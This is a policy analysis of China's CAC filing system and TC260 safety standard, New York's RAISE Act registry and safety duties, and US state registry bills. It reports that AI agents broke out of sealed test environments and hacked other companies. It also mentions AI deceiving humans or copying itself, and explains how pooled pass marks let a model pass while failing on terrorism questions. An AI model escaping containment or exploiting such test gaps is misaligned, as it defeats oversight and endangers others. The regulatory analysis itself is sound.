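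The same lawyers, however, say that unfiled services "may" face enforcement, including removal, particularly if they have many users or produce illegal content. Small unfiled services presumably often run undisturbed, which a strict licensing system would not allow.

The legal basis has hardly changed. The CAC's notices still cite the 2023 measures, and a general AI law is still some way off, although the government's planning agency said in July 2026 that it was speeding up work on one, according to the law firm digest *人工智能月刊* (植德律师事务所, 2026). This matters to a company whose filing stalls. An authority that refuses a licence normally has to make a decision the applicant can challenge, but a Chinese office that wants changes can leave the filing unfinished, which gives the company no refusal to appeal. The office could probably reconcile this with the 30-day limit in Article 25 by treating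 the materials as incomplete until the model's behaviour is acceptable.

### The numbers, and why they hide refusals

The CAC publishes its totals every few months. Bit Wise gives the figure for August 2024. The figures for the end of 2024 and 2025 come from Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* (2024) and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The business news outlet Yicai (第一财经) reported the June 2026 totals in *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). The latest totals are in the 20 November notice from the CAC (国家网信办), *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

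| Date | Generative AI services filed | API-based applications registered |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 190 | no figure |
| 31 December 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| 31 December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The CAC accepted about 37 filings a month in 2025 and about 50 a month in the first ten months of 2026. Registrations have grown faster. There were 224 registrations and 133 full filings in September and October 2026.

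These figures include only successful filings, so they don't show that the CAC accepts nearly everybody. The 133 services that completed filing in those two months could have come from 140 applicants or from 1,000. The CAC does not publish how many companies apply, give up or are still waiting. One of Bit Wise's lawyers said that a company can't really fail, because it can always adjust its model and try again. The refusal rate would therefore be close to zero even if officials were keeping dozens of models offline.

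The closest available figure for how many models could have been filed comes from the Chinese technology news site 36kr, which estimated in May 2024 that China had 305 models. About 45 percent of them, or roughly 137, had completed a filing. Research institutions had developed 60 of the 305 and may never have meant to offer them to the public. If none of those 60 had filed, the share among the other 245 would be about 56 percent. The remaining 108 or so of the 245 could have been waiting, stuck in repeated testing, sold only to businesses or never submitted.

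Waiting times would be more informative than refusals, since companies face delays when officials are dissatisfied. Beijing's average wait of two months is a start, but it presumably covers only accepted filings. A company that had spent a year adjusting its model would not be counted until its filing was accepted, and would never be counted if it gave up.

### Whether the filing covers a company, a service or a model

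Chinese officials describe the filings loosely. The CAC counts "services" in its notices, while the Beijing Municipal Government's web page *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) calls the same entries "registered large models". In law, the provider files a service that it offers to the public.

One model can therefore need more than one filing. Baidu, the Chinese search company, filed its ERNIE model under the deep-synthesis rules once as the provider of its consumer app and again as the technical supporter of products for business customers. Similarly, Apple's filing for phones did not give it a general right to offer its AI on every device. In July 2026 seven phone makers completed filings for on-device AI, and 每日新闻摘录 (2026), in *苹果Apple智能完成备案*, reported that a Shanghai subsidiary had made Apple's, for a service named "Apple Intelligence". By November Apple had completed a further filing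 step to add iPads and laptops, according to a headline listed alongside 第一财经's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

Some of the requirements concern the company itself. The ordinary filing begins with the company's details and requires information about its staff, organisation and internal security rules. Under the 2022 rules, the CAC must also cancel the algorithm filing of a provider that loses its business licence for serious violations. In Dubai, by contrast, a company can lose its licence over a breach involving an AI system. But a company in China cannot make a single filing that covers its future launches.

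The system is closer to a model-level rule, because officials test a particular model's answers, but it seems weak at tracking the model's updates. Article 24 requires a company to report changes to its filed details within ten working days. At the end of August 2026 there were 1,112 filed services, and over the next two months the CAC recorded a change to one of them, though developers update their models far more often than that. Perhaps most updates don't affect the filed details, or officials hear about them informally, since Bit Wise's sources described regular contact with companies after launch. On the published record, though, a new version of a filed chatbot rarely leads to a new filing, whereas an American device maker needs fresh clearance for a significant change.

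The filing requirement also depends on how a company uses a model rather than on how capable the model is. Article 2 of the 2023 measures exempts companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. A developer can therefore train a frontier model and use it internally or sell it only abroad without filing under the measures. The measures set no compute or capability threshold, so a small company's public chatbot needs a filing while a far more powerful model used only inside a laboratory does not.

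## What China's filing tests and how it is enforced

To get a filing number, the maker of a public chatbot must show the CAC that the service passes a security assessment. The assessment follows a technical standard with pass marks for the model's answers and its training data. Most of it concerns content that the Chinese state prohibits, and none of it measures whether a model could help somebody build a weapon or break into a computer system.

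### The standard and its 31 risks

TC260, the national committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, published the first version of its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* in February 2024. Under these requirements, a company can assess itself or hire an agency to do it. The company's legal representative and the managers responsible for the security and legal parts of the assessment must sign an in-house report. A company that falls short on some provisions reports that it "partially" meets the requirements and describes how it will meet the rest.

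The successor to the 2024 document is a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China (2025) issued as *Cybersecurity Technology*. It took effect on 1 November 2025 and keeps the earlier document's main numbers. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, which all have to pass the test, helped draft it. Tech Jacks Solutions' *TC260 National AI Standards* explains that GB/T marks a recommended standard, so this one does not bind companies by itself. But its introduction lists filing and registration as a purpose, and a company that wants a filing number can hardly ignore it.

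The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. For each risk, the company must write a minimum number of test questions designed to draw out a bad answer.

| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political and social content | 8 | subverting state power, harming the national image, separatism, terrorism, pornography, false information | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | ethnicity, belief, region, gender, age, health | 50 |
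| Commercial violations | 5 | copyright infringement, trade secrets, unfair competition | 20 |
| Other people's rights | 7 | privacy, personal information, defamation, physical or mental harm | 20 |
| Unreliable answers in sensitive services | 2 | grossly wrong or useless medical or financial information | 20 |

These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, three quarters of them in the first two groups. The whole bank must have at least 2,000 questions, so the company can choose the topics of the other 870. The company must update the bank every month.

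The company also needs a list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords, updated weekly, with at least 200 for each political and social risk and 100 for each kind of discrimination. The service must act against users who keep entering prohibited material. The 2024 document set the limit at three such inputs in a row or five in a day, while the 2025 standard lets the company choose its own limit.

Before collecting training data, a company must sample each source, such as a website or a data supplier. It cannot use a source if more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", a category that covers the first four groups in the table. It must then filter what it collects. When assessors check the filtered data, at least 96 percent of a random sample of 4,000 items must pass a human check, and at least 98 percent of a sample containing a tenth of the whole data set must pass an automated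 one. A company that uses foreign data must mix in a reasonable share of domestic data.

The privacy rule is much stricter on paper. Assessors draw at least 4,000 items at random, and the company needs the person's consent or another legal basis for any personal information in them. Hardly any company that trains on text from the open web could meet this requirement for every name in its data. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that published the English translation, said it was unclear how enforceable the stricter measures were, given how fast Chinese companies release new models.

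### How a model passes or fails

Suppose a company has built the smallest allowed question bank. It draws 1,000 questions at random, and its reviewers find at least one of the 31 risks in 70 of the model's answers. The model scores 93 percent, above the required 90. The company then draws another 1,000 questions and checks the answers with software, which flags 85, so the model passes again with 91.5 percent.

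The next test measures refusals with two more banks of at least 500 questions each. One bank has questions the model should refuse, and the other has questions it should answer. Assessors draw at least 300 questions from each. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions drawn from the first bank and at most 5 percent of those drawn from the second. If assessors draw 300 from each, it must refuse at least 285 from the first and at most 15 from the second.

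The engineers then train the model to be more cautious, and it refuses 290. But it now also refuses 18 of the harmless questions in the second set, so it fails again. The second set has to include questions about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and national heroes, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot avoid politics altogether. The chatbot has to give acceptable answers, which probably explains some of the repeated rounds of adjustment that lawyers described to Bit Wise.

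A serious weakness of the pass marks is that they pool all the risks, so a model could pass both tests while failing completely on one subject. In the smallest bank, 50 of the 2,000 questions are about terrorism or extremism, so about 25 would appear in a sample of 1,000. A model that gave a bad answer to every one would lose only 2.5 percentage points. In the refusal test, about 12 of the 300 questions would be about terrorism, and a model that answered all 12 but refused everything else would score 96 percent.

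The company also writes the questions and the rules for judging the answers. The main check is that officials try the service themselves through test accounts. They can ask whatever they like, and they can reject a model even if it scored 90 percent on the company's test.

After an important update, the company must reassess the model, but it does this in-house and keeps the records. This may be why updates rarely appear in the CAC's published lists.

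### Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control

No binding Chinese test covers a model's ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks, or the risk that people lose control of it. The 2024 document came closest, telling companies in its general provisions to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to pay attention to AI's possible use for writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons. But it set no questions, pass mark or reporting duty for any of these risks. The first draft of the national standard, in May 2024, left out these long-term risks, as a speaker noted in *AI Policy in China*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI. The final version also omits them.

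Some dangerous answers might still count as failures. A recipe for a nerve agent could fall under "other content prohibited by laws", or under harm to someone's health. A company could add questions about nerve agents to its question bank, and officials could ask them. The CAC doesn't publish its testers' questions, but all of Bit Wise's sources expected content control to be the priority. Loss of control doesn't fit the format, because it concerns what a system does when it acts by itself, and the assessment looks at answers.

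Other official documents discuss these dangers in much more detail. TC260 published version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 15 September 2025, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. Carnegie Endowment scholars (2025) call it perhaps the government's most detailed acknowledgement that modern AI training takes in knowledge useful for weapons. The framework warns that terrorists could obtain such knowledge through AI systems that look up documents, and it proposes keeping sensitive nuclear, biological, chemical and missile data out of training sets. It also discusses loss of human control.

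The framework is guidance, so a company that ignores it breaks no law. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the CAC as in no hurry to write new binding rules and as using TC260's annual updates to keep its influence. In the same month, TC260 published guidelines on responding to AI incidents. They don't explicitly address frontier risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, but they list an AI system sharing hacking techniques as an example of a content incident.

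Officials paid more attention to these risks in 2026. In July Xi Jinping mentioned loss of control over AI in a public speech, the first time he is known to have done so. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* includes contributors' doubts that he meant what the international AI safety community means by the term. In September TC260 released version 3.0 of the framework, and the regulator drew attention to loss of control and to biological risks from AI, according to briefings in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. A draft standard would grade AI applications on five security levels and give each application the strictest level that applies, according to China Briefing's *China's Draft Standard on AI Application Security Classification*.

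A Chinese standards report proposed eight new standards for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves. According to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, the report focuses mainly on near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, with some measures for limiting autonomy and letting people intervene. These standards are the most likely place for a binding test of dangerous behaviour to appear, but TC260 would still have to write one and the CAC would have to make filing depend on it.

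### Campaigns and penalties

The CAC enforces its AI rules partly through months-long campaigns in which provincial offices and large platforms look for violations together. By the CAC's count, the first phase of its 2025 campaign against AI misuse dealt with about 3,500 AI products. The first phase of the 2026 campaign, which began in April, dealt with more than 14,000.

The 2026 campaign put unfiled models first on its list of targets, followed by weak content filters, the planting of false data for AI models to repeat, and missing labels on AI-generated material. Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026) carried the CAC's notice of the results on 6 July. Besides the 14,000 websites, apps and agents, officials penalised more than 26,000 accounts and took down nine open-source data sets. The CAC did not say how many of the products had no filing, or how many it closed instead of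 ordering changes. About 1,600 services had completed filing or registration by the end of June. Even if only a quarter of the 14,000 were unfiled, they would outnumber those services by two to one.

The second phase targeted fake news, impersonation, violent or vulgar content and harm to children, and no longer listed unfiled services as a target. By early September it had removed 5.61 million items and dealt with 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026).

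In the best-documented case against large services, the CAC found in April 2026 that the video editor CapCut, the companion app Cat Box and the image generator Instant Dream AI had not properly labelled AI-generated content (GMT8 Press, *The Cyberspace Administration has lawfully dealt with websites and platforms*, 2026). All three belong to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026) reports that regulators questioned the services, ordered corrections, issued warnings and penalised the individuals responsible. Neither report mentions a fine.

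Fines for not filing are small. Under the 2022 filing rules, a company that fails to file gets a warning and an order to correct the problem. If it refuses, or the case is serious, the fine is between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan (at most about $14,000). A chatbot that earned 1 million yuan a month would cover the maximum fine in three days.

Losing access to users is a much heavier penalty. In the first phase of the 2026 campaign, Huawei's app store added a specific check for generative AI filings and labels. By September, the Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO and Vivo stores had tightened their vetting and were rechecking apps they already listed. The CAC can therefore keep an unfiled app away from most users without having to find its maker or take the maker to court.

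The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, sets heavier penalties for graver breaches, up to a fine of 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for security failures or prohibited content with especially serious consequences. Authorities can also close a website or revoke a company's business licence. The law's new article on AI adds little to these penalties because it gives the duties to the state. Yin and colleagues describe it as a mandate to improve ethical norms and strengthen risk monitoring and supervision. A company that finds its service producing illegal content must stop it at once and correct the problem, for example by retraining the model.

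AI service providers can also face criminal charges. In January 2026 a court heard the appeal in China's first case of an AI service provider sentenced to prison over pornography, according to the contents list of that month's *人工智能月刊*, the law firm digest. So the heaviest known punishment for running an AI service in China was for sexual content, under laws that apply whether or not the service has a filing.

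### What the filing does not reach

The filing duty covers only public services, so it misses models that companies use internally. Since March 2026, AI research projects have come under separate trial measures on ethics review. According to Han Kun's 2026 overview of Chinese AI rules, institutions set up ethics committees to examine their own AI research, and outside experts re-examine three kinds of high-risk project, including highly autonomous decision-making systems for safety-sensitive settings. That category could cover some dangerous research, but in most cases a committee that the developer appointed makes the first judgement. A service can skip the expert review if its filing already included an ethics review.

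Bit Wise found that products for business customers face much lower hurdles than public chatbots, although industry insiders said that officials sometimes count an enterprise product as public. A company could respond by concentrating on business customers, or by launching abroad while it waits for its filing number in China. Neither would reduce the risk from a model that is good at hacking, since a criminal group can open a business account or be based in another country.

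Downloadable weights are probably the largest gap. Keyword filters, limits on abusive users and monitoring staff are part of the service the company runs and do not come with the weights. For models built into phones, the 2025 standard requires a security module that reviews output and updates its keywords online, but anyone who downloads the weights can leave such a module out.

The Chinese developer Z.ai faced this problem in August 2026 with GLM-5.3, a model that was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. It delayed the release of the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It worked with vetted security partners during that time, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and then published the weights. The company chose to delay the release. The filing rules did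 not require it to, and they would not have let officials take the weights back afterwards.

Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers that Beijing was willing to tolerate the release of weights for DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3. This may be changing, though mostly outside the filing system. In July 2026 Reuters reported that officials had met AI companies to discuss export restrictions or licences for advanced models, possibly including open-weight ones, according to RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026). The options went as far as barring public releases (CNAS 2026). By late October China had new AI export controls, which Concordia AI described as "not the end of open weight".

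An export licence would cover what the filing misses, since it applies when a model leaves the country. But the officials were also considering making theft or leaks of Chinese model technology a national security offence, which suggests they wanted, at least in part, to protect a commercial and strategic asset. A licence designed for that purpose might block a harmless model that rivals want and allow the export of a dangerous one that is no better than what rivals already have.

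### More than censorship?

The obvious objection to treating this system as a template for AI safety is that it is censorship carried out through scored tests, and the standard largely supports that objection. Its strictest question quotas cover political and social content and discrimination, and it does not test what a model could do in the hands of a skilled attacker.

Bit Wise raises the possibility that the same filing process could one day govern frontier risks. The CAC can test a chatbot before launch and keep it offline, and these powers are hard for any safety regulator to acquire. Adding biological weapons as a 32nd risk would require a revision of the standard but no new licensing law, and companies already update their question banks every month.

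The existing test would need more than a new entry in its list of risks, however. A pooled pass mark of 90 percent may be tolerable for rude or biased answers, but even one useful answer about making a pathogen more contagious could be too many. The standard would therefore need a separate, much stricter limit for each grave risk. A bank of questions also measures mainly whether a model is willing to answer. To measure what it can do, testers have to get around its refusals, compare its help with what people can achieve without it, or give it a simulated network to attack. This work takes specialists and would have to be done before the model's weights were published, whereas the present filing requirement applies when a company launches a service.

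Chinese agencies may not have those specialists. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes both American and Chinese agencies as short of the capacity to evaluate frontier models, and in China responsibility is spread over many bodies, from the CAC and the technology ministries to the security services and the army. But the expertise exists elsewhere in the country. Concordia AI, which runs its own platform for monitoring frontier risks, reported in August 2026 that its risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold. The CAC's Shanghai office already pays contractors for security assessments, so it could buy such tests if the standard called for them.

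## New York's disclosure statement for large AI developers

From 1 January 2027, a large AI company will need a disclosure statement on file with New York State before it may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there. The company sends the statement to the Department of Financial Services (DFS), which regulates the state's banks and insurers. Like a license, the statement is required before a company can operate, but it consists mostly of names and addresses, and officials don't judge whether the company is fit to build the model.

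The disclosure requirement is section 1428 of the General Business Law, part of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. She objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*. The original act barred large developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendments, in New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), removed that ban and added section 1428. Hochul signed them on 27 March 2026.

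### Who has to file, and what they file

The act defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning by the developer. A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The act's first version measured size by compute instead, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Under the revenue test, a laboratory with revenue of $450 million in 2026 needs no statement during 2027, however much it earns that year. A start-up with billions from investors but no product to sell might not need one for years. The definition excludes companies that only use, host or build on other people's models.

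The statement must give the developer's name, any other names it trades under, its main address and each of its offices in New York. It must also name three people who will answer questions from the government. The section does not require any information about the models, not even their names or how many there are.

The rules on disclosing owners are stricter for private companies than for listed ones. Suppose four investors hold 18, 12, 7 and 4 percent of a private developer. Its statement must name the first three, along with anybody else who held at least 5 percent in the past five years. If the developer lists its shares on a stock exchange, it must name only holders of 50 percent or more, so it would name none of these four. Federal securities rules already make holders of more than 5 percent of a listed company identify themselves, which may be why the legislature required less of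 listed companies.

A company must renew the statement every two years, or earlier if ownership of the model changes or the reported details change materially. The office within DFS that runs the scheme publishes a list of the companies that have filed, without the contact details.

Large developers also pay for the scheme "in pro rata shares", a phrase the act doesn't explain. If the office cost $5 million a year and ten developers split the bill equally, each would pay $500,000. If a company stays off the register, the office can recover its unpaid share and also fine it.

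### Whether the statement is a licence

New York's disclosure statement is a registration. Under Biber and Ruhl's definition, an agency that grants permits has discretion over whether to grant them, and Section 1428 (reproduced in Public.law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*) gives the office no such discretion. The office can prescribe the form, collect the shares, publish the list, and fine companies that don't file, file false information or don't pay. It has no power to refuse, suspend or revoke a statement. There is no waiting period, so a company can lawfully start work the day it files and pays. Even a company that had just paid a penalty for ignoring its own safety rules could renew its statement immediately.

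The statement must contain "all the information required by the office", so the office could arguably treat an incomplete statement as no statement at all. Chinese officials may have turned a filing into prior approval in much this way. New York's office would find this harder because it can fine a company only after notice and a hearing, where the company could argue that it had answered every question. The office also cannot require anything except information, so a company that reported bad test results would still have filed.

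The ban on operating without a statement may have some legal force of its own. Section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law lets the attorney general ask a court to stop persistent illegality in running a business, and the RAISE Act leaves existing remedies in place. A developer that refused to file for months could probably face an injunction, but it could end the case by filing the statement.

### What it costs not to file

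The office can fine a company $1,000 for each day without a statement. A full year of fines would total $365,000, about 0.07 percent of the $500 million in annual revenue above which a developer counts as large.

The attorney general may be able to seek a further penalty for a missing disclosure statement. She can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one when a large developer fails to "publish or transmit" a document that the act requires. Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) interprets this as covering a missing disclosure statement, while the law firm Davis Polk mentions only the daily fines. The act's wording gives Wiley Rein's reading some support, since the daily fine applies "in addition to any other penalty" under the act. However, section 1428 refers to filing a statement, not transmitting one. On Wiley Rein's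 reading, a first year without a statement could cost up to $1.365 million, about one day's revenue for the smallest company covered.

These sums are probably enough to make companies file the disclosure statement. Filing costs almost nothing, and anyone can spot a missing company by reading the public list. OpenAI and Anthropic, two obvious candidates for the list, also told The New York Times that they supported the act, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

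The same fines would be far too small to enforce an expensive condition on filing. Suppose a company with $500 million in annual revenue could file only after a safety test that delayed its new model by two weeks. If the delay cost it just a tenth of its revenue for those weeks, it would lose about $1.9 million, five times the daily fines for a whole year. A company that cared only about money would skip the test and pay the fines.

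### The safety duties beside the register

The RAISE Act does contain safety duties, and the penalties for breaching them are much larger than the daily fine. These duties mostly concern "catastrophic risk", which the act defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The risk counts only if the model would contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control.

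| Duty | Who owes it | Who can penalise a breach | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| File a disclosure statement | Large developers | DFS office, and possibly the attorney general | $1,000 a day |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Large developers | Attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model | All frontier developers | Attorney general, against large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million |
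| Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | All frontier developers | Attorney general, against large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Send the office summaries of risk assessments on internal use, normally every three months | Large developers | Attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Make no materially false statement about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | Attorney general, against large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million |

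These duties apply to any company that meets the definitions, whether or not it has filed a disclosure statement, and breaking them does not affect its place on the register. The Dubai registrar, by contrast, can revoke a company's licence for breaching any DIFC law.

The safety framework is the strongest of the duties, because the attorney general can penalise a developer that doesn't follow its own. The framework has to describe, among other things, how the developer decides that a model's abilities have become dangerous, how it reduces the risk, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased weights. But the act sets no minimum for any of these, so a developer can reduce its legal risk by promising little. It can also change the framework, and has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and its reasons. A developer could loosen a testing rule on 1 March,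 release a model under the looser rule on 2 March and tell the public on 31 March. The 30-day rule seems to allow this, though it would look bad and an attorney general might argue that the change was a sham.

The transparency report is the only duty here that a company must repeat for each model. A large developer's report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how much outsiders were involved. The company can publish it on the day it releases the model, so nobody in government has to see it first. A report describing worrying results would still meet the requirement.

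The rule sets a short deadline for reporting incidents but defines them narrowly. Unauthorised access to a model's weights, including theft, counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Spangler (2026) reports in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* that by September 2026, several developers' AI agents had broken out of supposedly sealed test environments and hacked other companies. If nobody was hurt and the damage stayed below $1 billion, such a breakout would be reportable only if the agent had used deception to get around its developer's controls. The deception would also have to happen outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially higher catastrophic risk.

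A smaller frontier developer, such as a company with revenue of $100 million that trains a model above 10^26 operations, must publish transparency reports and report incidents, but the attorney general can seek penalties under the act only against large developers. Davis Polk points out that smaller developers therefore face no penalties under the act for false statements about catastrophic risk, and the same wording also excludes penalties for their late or missing reports.

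The act applies more effectively outside New York than the Dubai licence does outside its free zone. It covers models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state", so a Californian company that sells access to New Yorkers must comply even if it has no office there. But the act seems not to cover a model that its developer trains and uses entirely in California and never offers to anybody else. Developers often use their newest models internally before releasing them, and the quarterly summaries are meant to inform New York about that kind of use. A company with engineers in New York would be covered once they started using the model.

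### What the DFS office could add

The office can write rules to implement the act "as needed" and can consider further reporting and publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. California's comparable law gives its agency no such broad power.

The office could use this power to close some of the gaps. It could probably require companies to report stolen weights even if nobody has been hurt, since that is a demand for information. It could ask for the safety frameworks themselves, which the act gives as an example. It could also add questions about each model to the disclosure statement, such as its training compute and the date of its last test for dangerous abilities, so that the register would cover models as well as companies.

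A rule that made companies pass a test before release would be much harder to defend. The act's examples of further requirements all concern information, and nothing in the act calls for official approval of a model, so such a rule would not carry out any of its provisions. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), New York's highest court struck down an indoor smoking ban issued by a state health council, even though the council had very broad powers over public health. The court held that the council had made policy that belonged to the legislature, partly because lawmakers had repeatedly tried and failed to agree on the subject. A developer challenging a test requirement could point out that the legislature had passed a ban on unreasonably risky releases and then repealed it. Spangler reports that Hochul suggested the state could look into safeguards such as an AI "kill switch". On this reading,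 the office could require a company to report whether it can shut a model down, but could not require it to build a way to do so.

DFS has much stronger powers over banks than over AI developers. A state bank needs the department's approval to open, DFS examiners can inspect its records, and the department can take over a failing bank, as it did with Signature Bank in March 2023. DFS also licenses virtual currency businesses, and its 2015 rules require a licence holder to get written approval before offering a new product, so the company licence includes a product-level check. The RAISE Act put the new office in DFS but gave the department no comparable powers.

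Before the March amendments, National Law Review told developers to expect examinations as intensive as those of financial institutions, with detailed document requests and orders to change how they operate. That now looks doubtful, because the amended act lets the office receive and review reports but gives it no express power to enter a developer's premises, question staff or go through internal files. The office could learn from a summary that a company had tested its model, but would struggle to check whether the summary was accurate.

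DFS may have more influence over AI companies through the banks that buy from them. In September 2026 the department told banks and insurers that the launch of powerful new AI models can be a reason to update their risk assessments (Law360, *NY Flags AI Models As Cyber Risk Review Factor For Banks*). On 3 December it asked for information on how banks, financial technology firms and AI developers supervise agents that carry out tasks for customers (Faridi 2026, *NYDFS Requests Information On Agentic AI Oversight In Banks*). If the department judged a model unsafe for handling customers' money, it could press the banks it supervises to stop using it, and the developer would lose those customers without having broken any rule. But this pressure works only for dangers to banks and their customers, so it would not help much against a model that gave good advice on making a pathogen.

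### California and Illinois

California has most of the same safety duties without a register. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026 and uses the same compute and revenue thresholds. Developers must report critical incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, compared with 72 hours in New York, and fines go up to $1 million per violation. SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, a provision that New York dropped from the final RAISE Act. The omission matters because employees are among the few people who could tell the attorney general that a company was ignoring its framework.

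California's SB 53 imposes these duties without requiring developers to file a statement first. New York's register adds funding for the office, a phone number to call after an incident, and a public list of the companies that acknowledge they are covered. These help the regulator but don't make any model safer by themselves.

Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, requires independent audits of safety compliance, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). These audits may matter more than a register, because an auditor who can compare a company's framework with what its staff did is closer to an FDA factory inspector than anyone in the New York scheme. How much the audits achieve will depend on who chooses the auditor and what the auditor may see.

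### Preparations and the federal threat

Hochul announced plans for the new office, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), in early 2026. She made it responsible for the state's AI and digital technology laws in general, not only the RAISE Act, according to National Law Review's *New York Governor Unveils New AI Agenda* (2026). DIGIT made its first full-time hire in September, a little over three months before the act took effect. Marc Gilman, formerly head of compliance at the AI security company Theta Lake, became its deputy director.

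The registration portal opened on 10 November. Chip Dispatch reported that a spokesperson declined to give specifics on what the state would do to companies that didn't register. A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws. She chose a leader from inside her office and was still hiring staff, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

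A new research centre at the State University of New York's Binghamton campus will also give the state some of the technical expertise that a financial regulator lacks. The centre, which has $55 million in donations and capital funding, will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. Its researchers will study whether systems can be manipulated or produce dangerous results, according to CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026). The centre could give New York independent evidence about models on sale to the public, but it would need developers' cooperation to test unreleased ones, because the act doesn't require companies to hand over models.

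The act lets the office share incident reports and risk summaries with other government bodies. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes sending them to other states through a platform that financial regulators already use.

The federal government opposes laws like this one. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that announced a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the administration later called for federal law to override state rules on AI development. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thought the New York and California acts could be prime targets. In September 2026 a White House official told Newsday that a patchwork of state laws would hold back American innovation. But neither Chip Dispatch nor EconoTimes mentions a federal lawsuit against the RAISE Act in its November coverage,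 and an executive order can't cancel a state law without action by Congress or a court.

The RAISE Act also has a severability clause, which keeps the rest in force if a court strikes down one part. A legal challenge would most likely target the frameworks and risk reports, because they affect how companies develop AI. The disclosure statement is easier to defend, since it resembles the details that states collect from many other businesses. New York could therefore keep the register even if a court struck down the safety duties.

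## Other state registries, proposed and working

Before New York chose a register for a few large developers, legislators in Pennsylvania, Massachusetts and New York tried to register or license AI companies much more broadly. They introduced their main bills in 2023, and none became law. Registration under Pennsylvania's bill would have been voluntary, while New York's bill would have given officials some authority over changes to a company's software.

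### Pennsylvania: a form without a duty

Under HB 49, Pennsylvania's Department of State would have kept a registry of businesses "operating artificial intelligence systems" in the state (AGORA, *Pennsylvania HB 49 ("AI Business Registry")*, 2023). The form had spaces for the business's name, its IP address, the "type of code" it used for AI, the intent of the software and a contact person's details. An official would have learned very little from these answers. An IP address identifies an internet connection, and a company can have hundreds or change them at any time. "Type of code" could mean a programming language or a kind of model.

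The bill required the department to provide the form but did not explicitly require businesses to complete it. Applicants had to tick a box agreeing that the department could store their details, which makes the scheme look voluntary. The bill did not assign anyone to check the answers and set no penalty for not responding. Each year the department would have told two legislative committees how many businesses had registered and what the registry had cost.

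Pennsylvania's HB 49 was referred to the House Commerce Committee on 7 March 2023, the day it was introduced, and Open States' *HB 49* (2023) records no later action. An earlier version died in committee in 2022, according to LegiScan's *PA HB2903* (2022). While HB 49 was in committee, another legislator complained to Government Technology of a "lack of urgency" about AI among his colleagues.

### Massachusetts: from a register to a survey

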